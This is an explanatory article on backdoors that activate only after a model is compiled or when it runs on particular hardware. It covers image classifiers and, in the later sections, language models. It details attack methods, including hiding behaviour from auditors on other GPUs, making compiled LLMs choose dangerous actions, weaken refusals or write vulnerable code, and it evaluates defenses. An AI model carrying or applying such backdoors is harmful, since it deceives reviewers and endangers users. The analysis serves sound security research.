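Without a well-chosen trigger or a threshold, the later layers receive nearly the same values before and after compilation. Training then has to fit two different outputs to effectively the same input, which produces a mediocre backdoor that works equally well in both models, so a reviewer could find it in the source model. Without the final training, the altered bias reduces the network's accuracy and the trigger doesn't produce the attacker's class.

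In the row without a threshold, the trigger is just as strong and the training has the same goal, but the success rates before and after compilation differ by only 0.01 percentage points. The larger difference in the full attack therefore depends on placing the threshold in the gap left by rounding, which ordinary training did not find by itself.

### When the attacker does not know the compiler

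In the main experiments, the attacker has the same compiler as the victim. Chen and colleagues also compiled each attacked model under the five settings it was not prepared for. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the attack success rate varied. The backdoor in a VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on the Intel processor had a 100% success rate in all six settings. Other models transferred less well. The attacks generally transferred better to compilers on the Intel processor than to those on the GPU.

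The researchers attribute the variation to the different critical units that the attack selects for each setting. The attack could plausibly transfer between compilers that make similar changes to the early layers. If both combine a convolution with the batch normalization after it, for example, their results may fall on the same side of the threshold even though they don't match exactly. An attacker who knows only that the victim will compile the model could therefore still succeed, but not reliably.

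The attacker can also make the backdoor work in only one setting. To do this, the researchers treated the other compilers' results as though they came from the source model, and set the threshold so that only the chosen compiler's results exceeded it. The backdoor in a ConvNet prepared for torch.compile on the GPU had a success rate of 99.79% in that setting and 10.79% or 10.80% in the other five, which included torch.compile on the Intel processor.

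Because of this selectivity, a reviewer who tests a build for an Intel processor learns little about the build that a customer will run on a GPU, even if both come from the same version of the same compiler. The reviewer would have to test the exact combination of compiler and hardware that will be deployed, and would still need to find the trigger.

The small gap also creates a risk for the attacker. Eager execution on a different chip can round differently, so a reviewer's hardware might push the source model over the threshold and activate the backdoor before compilation. The targeting experiment suggests that an attacker could avoid this on hardware available for testing, but it doesn't cover every machine a reviewer might use. If the backdoor works in the source model, existing detectors have some chance of finding it.

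### "Natural triggers" in popular models

Chen and colleagues also looked for this kind of behavior in models that nobody had prepared for an attack. They compiled 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face with torch.compile on a GPU and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. One of the models they studied, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had almost 230 million downloads.

To find a trigger, the researchers started with 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and adjusted them until the two highest logits were nearly equal. If "tabby cat" has a logit of 7.300000 and "tiger cat" has 7.299999, a deviation of 0.000002 can reverse their order. The researchers kept the images on which the source and compiled models then disagreed. They replaced the least important pixels in each image with random values as long as at least 80% of the randomized versions still caused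 a disagreement. The remaining pixels were the trigger.

These triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a 224-by-224 image, which is a standard size for such models. The researchers emphasize that the replaced pixels can take an astronomical number of values, but nearly all of those combinations look like static. The experiment also didn't show that pasting a trigger onto ordinary photographs produces a class of the attacker's choosing, so the term "backdoor" fits the attack as designed much better than it fits these results.

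Near-ties are expected because any classifier that labels some images "cat" and others "dog" has a decision boundary where the two scores are equal, and rounding can move that boundary slightly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding near such boundaries against networks that a verification program had classified as robust. It also found that different implementations of a network make different errors. For a simple classifier, *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) shows that the order of addition can shift the boundary but can't affect inputs far enough from it.

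*Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison. It reports a search for images that one unchanged model classifies differently depending on which mathematical library multiplies its matrices. When both libraries were for ordinary processors, the search succeeded for 9% to 18% of CIFAR-10 images and 27% to 44% of ImageNet images. When one of them was NVIDIA's cuBLAS, it succeeded for 95% to 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of ImageNet images. This suggests that 31 out of 100 is not a good estimate of how many models have inputs on which compilation changes the answer. The figure of 31 also depends on how well the search works and on the 80% requirement, and the real number could be much higher.

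Möller and colleagues also required every result to be a valid image with 8-bit color values, so that it could be stored as an ordinary file. This makes the search harder, because the attacker can't adjust a pixel to seven digits. The search that Chen and colleagues describe doesn't round pixel values to 8 bits, so it is unclear how many of their optimized images would still work after being saved and reloaded.

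The two studies differ most on how fragile the disagreements are. Möller and colleagues measured the region around each image in which the two libraries still disagreed. For CIFAR-10 on a GPU, the largest regions extended to about 100,000 floating-point steps, which for a medium-gray pixel is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The natural triggers still worked at least 80% of the time after half the image was replaced with random values, although Möller's measurements suggest that this should almost always destroy a near-tie. Larger ImageNet models may behave differently, or some of the optimized images may produce unusually large deviations, but a near-tie alone doesn't explain such robustness. The result needs independent replication.

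### Are these just adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Natural triggers come from a similar search, and neither requires any change to the model. An ordinary adversarial example lies well past the decision boundary, so the source and compiled models usually make the same mistake, whereas a natural trigger lies in the narrow gap between the two models' boundaries, where they disagree. When Möller and colleagues tried a standard method for making adversarial examples, only 1.76% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images were classified differently on a processor and a GPU, compared with 95.26% for their own search.

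The ordinary kind is usually more useful to an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, since it doesn't depend on the compiler. A disagreement between the source and compiled models would help an attacker hide the attack from an investigator. If the investigator ran a suspicious image through the source model, the model might classify it correctly, which would make the error hard to reproduce.

DcL-BD differs from both because the attacker designs the model. One prepared patch then makes the model assign almost any photograph to a class the attacker chose in advance, without a separate search for each image. This makes the attack much more practical, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on the natural triggers.

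### Trying to remove the backdoor

Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning (training the model a little further) as a defense. It removed most of the effect in all three networks they tried.

| Network | Honest model | Attacked model | Attacked model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.95% | 100% | 24.43% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 9.95% | 100% | 18.39% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1.10% | 99.99% | 4.78% |

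The figures are attack success rates after compilation. Even a model without a backdoor assigns about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images to any one class, so fine-tuning removed roughly 84%, 91% and 96% of the excess over that baseline. The researchers consider this insufficient, and they are right for a system that an attacker can try repeatedly, because a backdoor that works on one image in seven is still usable. Many users also lack the means to retrain, as with quantized models.

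Part of the backdoor may survive training on clean images because the critical unit is inactive on them, so the training does little to change the weights that matter only when the unit is active. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a single step of further training removed most backdoors, but those backdoors work by moving the decision boundary close to particular images, and a small change in the weights can easily disrupt that.

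Fine-tuning did not eliminate natural triggers either. Starting from 1,000 inputs, the researchers still found 88, 98 and 126 in the three networks. This is little evidence for or against fine-tuning as a defense against DcL-BD, because further training moves a classifier's decision boundary but can't remove it.

A less demanding defense is to add random noise to the input. Möller and colleagues calculate a tiny amount of noise from each input and a secret key, so the model gives the same answer every time but an attacker can't predict the rounding. This reduced the success rate of their own attack on CIFAR-10 with a GPU from 95.26% to zero, with no measurable loss of accuracy. It might also disrupt DcL-BD, whose threshold sits in an extremely narrow gap. But noise could push the critical unit above the threshold as easily as below it, so the defense might make the backdoor unreliable without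 removing it. If applied to the source model, the noise might even activate the backdoor before compilation, although a tester would need an input containing the trigger to see it.

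## January 2026: backdoors activated by the type of GPU

Two chips can round the same calculation differently. This could spoil DcL-BD by activating its backdoor too early, but an attacker can also use the difference as the trigger. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that one model classifies the same photograph differently on two NVIDIA GPUs. The photograph contains no patch or added noise, and the attack doesn't require compiling the model.

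The researchers imagine a victim who develops software on small GPUs and runs it on more powerful ones in production. The attacker supplies the model, for example through Hugging Face, and wants it to misclassify a particular image only in production. If someone investigates the mistake on a development machine, the model will classify the image correctly.

### One sum on two GPUs

The paper illustrates the effect with a table of 100 by 100 numbers, all equal to 0.01. Squaring every number and adding up the squares should give 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The researchers did this through a matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic:

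A100: 0.9999999403953552

H100: 0.9999990463256836

Just below 1, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000006 apart. The A100's result is therefore one step below the exact answer, and the result from the H100, a newer chip, is sixteen steps below. Both chips work correctly, but the software selected a different kernel for each, and the two kernels grouped the additions differently.

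NVIDIA guarantees bit-identical results from its matrix library only within one version of the library, and only on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of streaming multiprocessors, the units that carry out the calculations (*cuBLAS* manual, 2026). An update to the library can therefore change the last digits of a result even on the same hardware.

There are even more ways to compute convolutions, the main operation in many image networks. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) reports which convolution algorithms the TensorFlow framework selected on different GPUs. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 used the same algorithm for the first 15 convolutions of a network but diverged in the last few, where the GTX 1650 switched to a method that needs fewer multiplications but rounds at several stages.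 TensorFlow chose by timing the candidates just before the first prediction, so the choice could vary even on a single GPU. One P100 produced four different results in 33 sessions with the same model and image. These differences rarely changed a prediction, since nobody had designed the models to make that happen.

### Moving the decision boundary

A model's weights thus define a family of nearly identical functions, one for each hardware setup. Möller and colleagues write *f*(*x*; *h*) for the logits that a model produces for input *x* on hardware *h*. The attacker wants the class with the highest logit to differ between two devices:

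argmax *f*(*x*; *h*₁) ≠ argmax *f*(*x*; *h*₂).

Because one logit usually leads by far more than any rounding error, the attacker first retrains the model on one device to remove the lead for a chosen image. Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

*L* = *αD* + *βK* + *γR*

- *D* is the highest logit minus the second-highest. It is zero when the two are tied.
- *K* is the amount by which any other class exceeds the image's original class, or zero if the original class is ahead.
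- *R* is the distance between the new weights and the original ones, ‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖. It discourages changes that would affect other images.

The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* weight the terms. Suppose the chosen photograph shows a cat, and the model gives "cat" a logit of 7.3 and "dog" 5.1. Then *D* is 2.2 and *K* is 0, so training brings the two logits together. If training goes too far and leaves "cat" at 6.2 and "dog" at 6.3, both *D* and *K* are 0.1, and both terms push "cat" back up. Training should end with "cat" barely ahead on the first device.

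### Splitting the two devices

Training can bring the image to the boundary because gradients show how a small change in each weight would affect the logits. Training the model directly to answer "cat" on one GPU and "dog" on the other is difficult because the formulas for gradients treat arithmetic as exact, and in exact arithmetic the two GPUs compute the same function. The two goals would then pull the same weights in opposite directions. Rounding also happens in jumps, so training has no smooth slope to follow, and it differs between devices.

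The attacker has to finish the job by trial and error. One way is to change the order of additions. The earlier example of a machine that keeps three digits shows why this can work. Suppose that device A adds a list of numbers from left to right and device B adds it from right to left:

| Order of the numbers | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| 1230, 4, 4 | 1230 | 1240 |
| 4, 1230, 4 | 1230 | 1230 |
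| 4, 4, 1230 | 1240 | 1230 |

The exact sum is 1238 in every row. Reordering the numbers can create a disagreement, remove it or reverse it.

The attacker can reorder the units between two consecutive linear layers, moving each unit's weights along with it. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two weight matrices and *P* is a matrix that shuffles the units, then *W*₁*W*₂ = (*W*₁*P*)(*P*⁻¹*W*₂), because the shuffle and its inverse cancel. (The paper prints *P* to the left of *W*₁, where it generally would not cancel.) The shuffled model is mathematically equivalent to the original and differs only in rounding.

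The other way is to flip a few of the bits that store the model's parameters, five in these experiments. This changes the function slightly even in exact arithmetic, and some flips can damage the model, so the researchers rejected any candidate that kept less than 95% of the original performance.

The full method alternates between the two steps. In each round it moves the boundary, creates 256 candidate models by shuffling or flipping bits, and checks whether any of them gives different results on the two devices. Six rounds were enough for good results.

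The researchers measured how much each part of the attack contributed in a vision transformer (ViT), the only one of their three networks with the consecutive linear layers that shuffling requires. Moving the boundary was enough by itself in 56% of attempts, because rounding happened to put the devices on different sides of it. Adding shuffles raised the success rate to 90%, adding bit flips instead raised it to 94%, and adding both raised it to 96%.

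### Results on five GPU configurations

Möller and colleagues tested an H100, an A100, a virtualized partition of an A100, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They used only NVIDIA hardware because another manufacturer's chips would have required different software, which would have added deviations of its own. Besides the ViT, they attacked ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, which rely mainly on convolutions. All three models used public, pretrained weights for ImageNet.

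The five configurations form ten pairs. For each pair, the researchers ran the attack 100 times, each with a fresh copy of the model and a randomly chosen training image. They did this in the 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack on EfficientNet succeeded every time. For the ViT, each GPU's success rate averaged between 94% and 98% over its four pairings. The paper reports success rates above 94% for all but one pair, but this can't be quite right, since some of the ViT's averages were 94% with a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. A classifier that had been right 70% of the time would still be right about 69.9% of the time, a drop that a buyer would hardly notice.

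The exception was ResNet on the A100 and its partition, where the attack failed. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) can divide one chip among several users. As NVIDIA's *Concepts* explains, each partition gets its own share of the memory and the streaming multiprocessors. ResNet gave bit-identical results on the whole chip and the partition, so there was no deviation to exploit. The averages for the whole chip and the partition are 75% because each combines three pairs at 100% with one at zero.

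The ViT and EfficientNet produced different results on the whole chip and the partition. A different number of available multiprocessors could cause the library to use another kernel for some operations, although the paper attributes the difference only to a slightly altered execution environment. ResNet may not be a complete exception, since its averages in the 16-bit formats were 75.75% and 75.50%, which work out to three and two successes in 100 for the pair that should have had none.

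Apart from that pair, success rates in the 16-bit formats averaged at least 99.75%. The 32-bit results matter more because they help show whether higher precision prevents the attack. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) describes an earlier proposal to make language models more consistent by storing numbers in 16 bits but calculating in 32. This should reduce accidental disagreements, but it offers much less protection against an attacker, who can compensate for smaller rounding errors by moving the image closer to the boundary.

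In a harder test, the model had to misclassify the image on one configuration and classify it correctly on all the others.

| The only configuration that misclassifies the image | ViT | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 64% | 99% | 94% |
| A100 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| A100 partition | 93% | Not tested | 94% |
| A40 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 66% | 96% | 99% |

A reviewer could therefore test such a model on several kinds of GPU, using the image the attacker had chosen, and see nothing wrong. The attack could even target a partition of an A100 without activating on the whole chip.

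### A few chosen images

The attack becomes harder as the attacker adds images. With up to four images in one model, the success rate stayed above 50%, but with five the attack was no longer effective. The images were unrelated, so each needed its own local change to the decision boundary. A change that brings one image to a tie can disturb another, and the combined changes must leave the model's ordinary behavior intact.

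A hardware-triggered backdoor works only for images that the attacker selected before releasing the model. This is the main difference from DcL-BD, whose patch makes a compiled model assign almost any photograph to the attacker's class. The published method also doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the loss raises whichever class is already in second place. For an ImageNet photograph, that class is often similar to the correct one, such as another breed of dog. Later work on language models, including *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), removed the restriction to chosen inputs.

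The narrower attack is probably harder to detect. The model has no universal patch for Neural Cleanse and similar detectors to find, even on the GPU that activates the backdoor, though the paper didn't test any detectors. An ordinary accuracy test would catch the attack only if it included the chosen image, which could be any photograph. But the attack requires that image's two highest logits to be almost equal, so a defender could flag production inputs with this property. This would also flag some harmless images, and nobody appears to have tested this defense against the attack.

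The attacker has to know how the victim resizes and prepares images, because the image must reach the model almost exactly as planned. The attacker also has to know which GPUs the victim uses and be able to run candidate models on the same types, which cloud companies rent out. The number format and the batch size (how many inputs the GPU processes together) matter too. The library version presumably also matters, given the limits of NVIDIA's guarantee, but the researchers did not test different versions.

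### Where the difference arises

To find the layers responsible, Möller and colleagues ran the chosen image through a backdoored model on one GPU up to a certain layer, then copied the intermediate result to a second GPU and ran the remaining layers there. They varied the layer at which they switched GPUs to see which layers shifted the logits from one answer to the other.

In a ViT prepared for an A100 and an H100, nearly all of the shift came from the first layer, the network's only convolution. In ResNet and EfficientNet, small deviations accumulated over many layers, moving back and forth until they crossed the boundary.

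Making a ViT's first layer compute identically on every GPU would probably not protect it. That layer already gives identical results on some pairs of GPUs, and the attack works just as well on those pairs because the smaller deviations in the attention and linear layers are sufficient.

The researchers also tried using only bit flips to change only the first layer's weights. The success rate fell from 96% to 95%. Altering an early layer changes the inputs to later layers, which changes the rounding in those layers. The layer that the attacker edited can therefore be far from the layer where the GPUs' results differ, so finding one doesn't lead an investigator to the other.

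### The defenses

Möller and colleagues tested four changes that a victim might make, two of which could easily happen by accident.

Changing the batch size can make the library select different kernels. The researchers tested the attack on batch sizes they hadn't prepared it for, filling each batch with copies of the chosen image. Depending on the model and the GPUs, the success rate stayed near 100% or dropped to about 50%, 20% or almost zero. A victim can't know in advance which will happen, so batching is a poor defense.

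Mixed precision, which runs parts of a 32-bit model in a 16-bit format to save time, was more disruptive. About 25% of the backdoors in the ViT survived, 20% in EfficientNet and 10% in ResNet. An attacker who expected mixed precision could presumably prepare the model for it, since the attack also works in 16-bit formats.

Random noise in the input had little effect up to about 1,000 floating-point steps per value, but the backdoors soon stopped working as the noise grew beyond that. For a medium-gray pixel stored as a number between 0 and 1, 1,000 steps are less than a fiftieth of one of the 256 brightness levels. Noise of a single brightness level, which people could not see, would therefore be far more than enough to disable the backdoors. Saving the photograph again as a JPEG might also disable them, because compression often changes pixels by whole levels.

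Fine-tuning worked best. The table shows the share of backdoors that remained after one, two or three training steps, each on 256 clean ImageNet images.

| Network | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5.98% | 2.24% | 0.62% |
| ResNet | 0.34% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
| EfficientNet | 0% | 0.20% | 0% |

Three steps use only 768 images, so this takes far less compute than the retraining that defenders might need against other backdoors. The researchers recommend changing the model this way rather than relying on incidental differences in how the victim runs it.

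All four tests count a backdoor as working if the two GPUs disagree, so a defense counts as fully successful even if both GPUs give the same wrong answer. This is a real possibility for an image that the attacker has moved to the boundary, because noise or a training step could push it to either side. Making the GPUs agree again helps an investigator reproduce the mistake, but the figures don't show how often the defenses restored the correct answer.

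A more direct remedy would be to make every GPU round the same way. NVIDIA's CUB library already has a mode that does this for some sums. It sorts numbers into a fixed set of size ranges and adds them in a fixed structure, so different GPUs get identical results. A network would need the same guarantee for all its matrix multiplications and convolutions, and would lose some of the speed gained by choosing the best kernel for each chip. Testing the model on the production hardware and software is simpler but, as with DcL-BD, exposes the backdoor only if the tester tries an input that triggers it.

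## May to November 2026: language-model backdoors activated by compilation or platform

A large language model generates text by repeated classification. At each step it assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, adds the chosen token to the text, and runs again on the longer text. A rounding difference that changes one token can therefore change everything after it. For example, a reply that starts with "Sure" usually continues differently from one that starts with "Sorry".

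Chen and colleagues had tested DcL-BD only on language models that classify text, and the hardware-triggered backdoors built by Möller and colleagues worked on at most a few images. Between May and November 2026, three teams built similar attacks for models that generate text.

### Inputs chosen in advance

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues described two attacks that make a model misbehave only after torch.compile has compiled it. In their scenario, a developer downloads a model, tests it in eager execution because that is easier to debug, and turns on compilation only when deploying it.

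One of the attacks handles inputs that the attacker picks in advance, and the text needs no trigger. The idea is the same as in the hardware-triggered backdoors, with compilation in place of a second GPU: training moves the decision boundary so close to the chosen input that rounding decides the answer. The loss is

*L* = *λ*₁(*ℓ*₁ − *ℓ*₂)² + *λ*₂*R*,

where *ℓ*₁ is the logit of the correct token in eager execution, *ℓ*₂ is the logit of the token the attacker wants, and *R* penalizes large changes to the model. Suppose the input is a film review that the model should label "Positive" and the attacker wants it to label "Negative". After each update, the attacker runs the review with and without compilation, and stops as soon as the eager model answers "Positive" and the compiled one "Negative". If training reaches a tie without producing this split, the attacker adds a little random noise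 to the weights and continues.

Unlike the hardware-triggered backdoors, this attack lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. It also trains a LoRA adapter instead of changing the original weights. The adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a layer's weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 for the same layer has only 16,000. People often share adapters as separate files, so an attacker could publish one for somebody else's trustworthy model.

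Each chosen input needs its own training run, and the effect rarely extends to other inputs. In an ablation study, using only the term that closes the gap succeeded 62.5% of the time.

### One learned trigger

The other attack works on any input to which the attacker adds a trigger. As in DcL-BD, the attacker first optimizes a trigger, then subtracts a threshold just before an activation function, and finally trains the later layers to react to what remains.

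Chen and colleagues always split the network at its first activation function, whereas Wang and colleagues measure every layer and choose the one where eager and compiled execution differ most. They also select the dimensions (individual numbers in that layer's output) that differ most. They train the trigger to push those dimensions to a high value that barely varies between inputs, then subtract the average of that value in eager execution. This leaves numbers near zero in eager execution and slightly displaced from zero in compiled execution. Finally, they freeze the earlier layers and train the later ones to respond maliciously to triggered input in compiled execution and correctly in all other cases.

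The researchers' explanation of why this works has a gap. DcL-BD relied on ReLU's sharp cutoff at zero, but Llama and Qwen models use a smoother function, SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Near zero, SiLU roughly halves its input, so 0.001 becomes 0.0005 and −0.001 becomes −0.0005. The researchers write that SiLU suppresses the eager values and amplifies the compiled ones, but at this scale it roughly halves both, and the later layers have to distinguish two very small numbers.

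Their ablation study also suggests that the threshold matters less than it did in DcL-BD, where removing it almost completely erased the difference between the source and compiled models. Without the threshold, a Llama model gave the correct answer to 75% of triggered inputs before compilation and the attacker's answer to 92.5% after it. With the threshold, the figures were 80% and 100%. The threshold may matter less because the numerical deviations are larger here. One cause of the deviations that the researchers list is TF32, a fast mode on NVIDIA chips that keeps only about three significant decimal digits in matrix multiplications.

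### Could a user type the trigger?

A user almost certainly cannot type the trigger in the attack as published. A language model converts each token into a vector by looking it up in an embedding table, but Wang and colleagues optimize the trigger's vectors directly instead of searching for words. Suppose the table contained only "cat" at (0.2, 0.9) and "dog" at (0.3, 0.8), and the best trigger was (0.7, 0.1). A user could type "cat" or "dog" but not the trigger. Real tables have many thousands of rows with a thousand or more numbers each, and an optimized vector is very unlikely to match any of them.

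The attacker would have to pass vectors directly into the deployed program, but in the paper's threat model the attacker has no control over the victim's deployment. A malicious publisher could probably get around this by storing the trigger's vectors in the embedding table as the entries for a few rare tokens, then typing those tokens. Chen and colleagues adjusted the vectors for their trigger words in much this way. Wang and colleagues do not describe such a step, so their results show what happens once the vectors reach the model, but not how an outsider would get them there.

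The standard Llama and Qwen models have no bias at the point in the network where the threshold applies, so the researchers subtract the threshold values with a hook, a piece of code attached to the layer. A published model would need either that code or extra parameters, and a careful reviewer could notice either one. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the deployed model needs no change in architecture.

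### Ninety percent on average

The experiments used four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and four tasks, each with two possible answers. The models had to label film reviews, choose a tool for an agent, decide whether a robot should carry out an action, or judge whether a medical treatment was safe. In the last three tasks, the malicious answer was always the dangerous one. For example, the compiled model would choose to format the hard drive when the user wanted to free up disk space, or approve 30,000 mg of aspirin for a mild fever.

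The table averages each model's results with the learned trigger over the four tasks. The compiler used its default backend, TorchInductor.

| Model | Triggered inputs answered correctly before compilation | Attack success after compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.5% | 88.4% |

The attack succeeded 90% of the time on average across the 16 combinations of model and task, ranging from 70% to 100%. On clean inputs, every model answered every question correctly before and after compilation. Those scores cover only the four narrow tasks the attacker had trained the models on, so they don't show that the models kept their general abilities. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/80, which suggests that each task had only 80 test questions.

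The evidence is much weaker for CUDAGraphs, another torch.compile backend, which records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it to reduce overhead. The paper's text gives an average success rate of about 74%, but the rates in its table average 61%, and a separate test of attacks transferred from TorchInductor gives 34% for one model. The table also shows that the models answered only 58% of triggered questions correctly in eager execution. Since each question had two possible answers, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about 42% of the time without compilation and 61% with it, which makes it a poor backdoor in both modes. Replaying the same GPU routines shouldn't by itself change how they round, which may be why the attack worked poorly with CUDAGraphs.

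Wang and colleagues also trained an adapter to affect refusals. In their published example, a Qwen model was asked for help breaking into a government database. Its reply began with an apology in eager execution and with "Sure" after compilation, but both replies went on to offer a strategy, so the example shows a change in the opening words more than the loss of a safeguard. The researchers say that compilation "occasionally" made unsafe replies more common but don't give a rate.

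They swapped intermediate results between eager and compiled runs to find where the deviations arose. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, accounted for 70% to 80% of the final difference in logits, and the attention layers accounted for most of the rest.

### Four defenses without figures

Wang and colleagues propose the same four defenses that Möller and colleagues had tested on image models: adding a little random noise to the input embeddings, changing the batch size, changing the number format, and fine-tuning briefly on clean examples. Each should disturb the numerical conditions that the attacker prepared. Wang and colleagues call fine-tuning effective in their conclusion, but they report no success rates for any of the four defenses.

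The earlier results on hardware-triggered backdoors are probably a fair guide to the version with chosen inputs, since both attacks place particular inputs on the decision boundary. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of those backdoors, but changing the batch size was unreliable. DcL-BD more closely resembles the version with a learned trigger, and fine-tuning did not fully remove it. Relying on the paper's optimistic conclusion for that version would be unwise without measurements.

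Another suggestion is to run the uncompiled model as a reference and flag any request on which the compiled model's output differs substantially. This could catch a malicious answer as it occurs, even if nobody knows the trigger, but running the slower model as well would remove much of the benefit of compilation.

### Telling 23 platforms apart

FloatDoor, which Loose and colleagues at the University of Lübeck published in June 2026, makes a model misbehave whenever it runs on the attacker's chosen platform (a chip and the software that runs the model on it). The attack needs no trigger in the input and no particular action by the user.

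The researchers began by measuring how much platforms differ. They ran Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 23 platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs, server processors from Intel, AMD, Amazon and Alibaba, and Apple's chips. They compared the residual stream, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer for each token and to which every layer adds its own result. For an input *x*, the discrepancy between platforms A and B is

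Δ*h* = *h*(*x*; A) − *h*(*x*; B).

In the 16-bit bfloat16 format, a single layer was enough to make most pairs of platforms give different results on at least some prompts, and each further layer widened the gap. Of the 253 possible pairs among the 23 platforms, only a pair of Intel Xeon processors and a pair of AMD EPYC processors consistently gave matching results. None of these four processors can calculate directly in bfloat16, so their software uses 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves smaller differences.

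The software path strongly affected the results on Apple's chips. Four of them, from the M1 to the M4, gave distinguishable results when the model ran on their built-in GPUs, as it normally would. When the researchers ran the model on the CPU cores instead, all four chips gave matching results, which still differed from those of any other manufacturer's chip.

### Making the platform readable

These differences are present in every prompt, but they are too small and irregular to control what the model writes. FloatDoor uses one LoRA adapter to turn them into a clear signal and another to act on it.

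Gradients don't account for rounding, so an attacker can't use them directly to train a signal that distinguishes two platforms. To get around this, Loose and colleagues ran their training prompts through the unmodified model on each platform and saved the outputs of an early layer, which they number 8. They then trained the following layers on a single machine, using the saved values as inputs. Each platform now corresponded to a different input to the same function, which ordinary training can handle. Chen and colleagues had recorded the outputs of compiled layers for a similar reason. The layers up to number 8 had to stay frozen, because any change to their weights would have changed their rounding and erased the recorded differences.

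The training looks at one position in the text, the marker that opens the model's reply, since every prompt in the chat format contains it. It adjusts the adapter and, at the same time, a direction *w* in the space of the residual stream at layer 14. The main term of the loss is

max(0, *m* − *w* · Δ*h*),

where *w* · Δ*h* measures how far apart the two platforms lie along *w*, and *m* is a target distance of 125. If the platforms start 3 apart, the loss is 122, and training pushes them further from each other. Once they are 125 apart, the loss is zero and the pushing stops. Two more terms prevent the adapter from reaching the target just by inflating every value, and keep the model's answers close to those of the original.

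With three platforms, the method learns a direction for each. It first subtracts the average of the three vectors, which removes whatever the prompt contributes to all of them.

The researchers then ran the altered model on the actual platforms with 1,000 new prompts and tried to identify each platform from the residual stream. They also trained a simple version of the second adapter, which makes the model begin every reply with an invisible character that differs by platform. Anyone with the raw text could tell from the character what hardware had produced the reply.

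| Platforms to tell apart | Platform identified from the residual stream | Replies with the right invisible character |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200, Alibaba Yitian-710 | 100% | 96% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA A100 | 100% | 99% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA H100 | 100% | 92% |
| AWS Graviton, Google TPU, NVIDIA H200 | 100% | 98% |
| NVIDIA H200, A100 and DGX Spark | 87% | 95% |

The H200 and H100, which belong to the same generation, were the hardest pair to separate. The distance between them reached only 68 of the intended 125, but that was enough to tell them apart. For the three NVIDIA systems in the last row, the invisible character was correct more often than the identification, presumably because the later layers can combine more evidence than one direction per platform provides. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, two standard tests of knowledge and common sense, stayed within one percentage point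 of the original model's on average.

### Vulnerable code on one GPU

The adapter that changes the output covers only the layers after layer 14. Its training data pairs each prompt with a different answer for each platform. The prompt and weights are the same on every platform, so only the signal can account for the different answers, and training links each answer to the signal. Finally, the attacker merges both adapters into the weights, so the published model has the usual architecture and no separate component to find.

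For the main demonstration, Loose and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-8B and a public dataset that pairs programming tasks with safe and vulnerable solutions. The target platform was an A100, and a hypothetical auditor used an H200. They tested the model on an older, independent set of Python tasks prone to security mistakes, and scanned the generated code with CodeQL, which detects such flaws automatically.

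Before the researchers added the second adapter, 11.8% of the solutions were vulnerable. Afterward, the same prompts produced vulnerable solutions 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. The A100 rate had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points over three runs. On the auditor's H200, the increase over the baseline was 3.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.3, so a reviewer there would have trouble telling it from chance. The test tasks were chosen for their difficulty, so ordinary programming tasks would probably give lower rates on both GPUs.

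Attackers can also use this method to target particular groups of users. For instance, Alibaba's Yitian processors run mainly in Alibaba's own cloud, so a model that misbehaved only on them would mainly affect that company's customers. The researchers point out that attackers could also use the method to spread misinformation to the users of one platform.

### Why a broken signal is not yet a safe model

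Loose and colleagues tested four defenses on the version that writes invisible characters on an H200 and an H100. Running the whole model in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the attack's success from 100% to zero. They used this to approximate LayerCast, a published method that stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Deleting the smallest 10% of the weights also reduced it to zero, whether they ranked the weights by size alone or also accounted for their typical inputs. Each of these three changes moved the scores on the two standard tests by less than one point. Deleting weights has almost no drawback, whereas 32-bit arithmetic noticeably slows the model.

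Adding random noise to the weights was less dependable. At the three lowest noise levels, the average attack success rate was 39%, 38% and 65%, with large differences between runs. The lowest level that reduced it to about 1% also lowered the model's score on each test by more than four points.

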